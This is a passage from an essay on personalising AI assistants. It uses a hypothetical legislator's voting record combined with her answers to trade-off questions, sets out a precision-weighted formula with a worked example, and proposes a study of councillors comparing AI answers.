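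But even the shortest run took 60 choices, more than most people would answer before getting advice on a ballot measure. A language model also doesn't get tired or change its mind as a person might. The method's arithmetic should apply to questions in text, but we don't know how much it would help real users. An assistant would probably do better with two or three direct questions than 60 comparisons, especially if Ruth could explain her answers.

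### A guess that the person can correct

Combining Ruth's public record with her answers requires a decision about how much each should count. Lee and colleagues combine evidence from a user's separate comparisons by weighting each estimate by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The same rule could combine a record with answers:

combined estimate = (m₁/s₁² + m₂/s₂²)/(1/s₁² + 1/s₂²),

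where m₁ and m₂ are the two estimates and s₁ and s₂ are their standard errors.

Suppose we estimate from Ruth's record that she values lower rents over local control by 0.5, with a standard error of 2. From her answers to four trade-off questions, we estimate −1, with a standard error of 1. The combined estimate, which gives her four answers together four times the weight of her record, is −0.7, so the assistant should now expect her to lean toward no.

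The standard error of a legislator's voting record has to allow for both chance and steady party pressure, which doesn't average out over more votes. An assistant that treated each vote as independent evidence would eventually become so confident in the record that it gave her own answers almost no weight.

Ruth should also be able to see what the assistant has inferred and correct it. That is difficult if the profile is a list of weights, and labeling the weights may not help. The RBD paper tried to describe its shared direction by comparing it with named qualities such as confidence and fluency. It defined each quality using pairs of answers that a language model had written to differ in that quality. When a different language model wrote the pairs from the same instructions, the definitions matched only partly, and for repetition they pointed in opposite directions. If an assistant told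 Ruth she disliked repetition, it might therefore be reporting a result of how repetition was defined rather than a preference of hers.

Ruth can judge statements about her own acts more easily. The assistant could mention that she signed a petition for a town veto over a state highway and ask whether she feels the same way about apartments near stations. This approach resembles the predicted rubrics in Ma and colleagues' study, which worked better than raw history because they concerned the question at hand. The assistant should ask neutrally, since people may revise their values when a system suggests reasons, as some participants did in the study of verbal reward models. If Ruth says the highway was a special case, the assistant should give the petition less weight in this decision but keep it in her profile.

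### From public acts to AI responses

None of these studies used a person's votes or donations to predict which AI responses they would prefer. PAL, LoRe, RBD and the other factor models learn from comparisons and predict more comparisons of the same kind. Ma and colleagues come closer, because their profiles include users' earlier questions and the background to them. But asking for help with a problem at work is very different from a vote cast in front of a party and an electorate.

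This step could fail even if Ruth's record measured her political values perfectly. An assistant would have to translate her position on building and public spending into weights on qualities of text. To learn that translation, developers need people who have both a public record and comparisons, just as Bonica needed legislators with both donors and votes. The translation probably works better for policy recommendations than for tone or length.

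Several hundred councillors could each privately compare pairs of AI answers, some about local policy and some about everyday matters such as planning a trip, and repeat a few of the comparisons a month later. Researchers would then predict each councillor's choices from the shared model, their party, a party colleague's record and their own record, with and without their answers to a few chosen questions.

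If the two models gave different predictions on a tenth of the comparisons, the study would need about 8,000 comparisons, or 20 from each of 400 councillors, to reliably detect a one-percentage-point difference in accuracy. It would need more if each councillor's choices were closely related. If a party colleague's record predicted Ruth's choices as well as her own did, the assistant would gain nothing by looking up her record.
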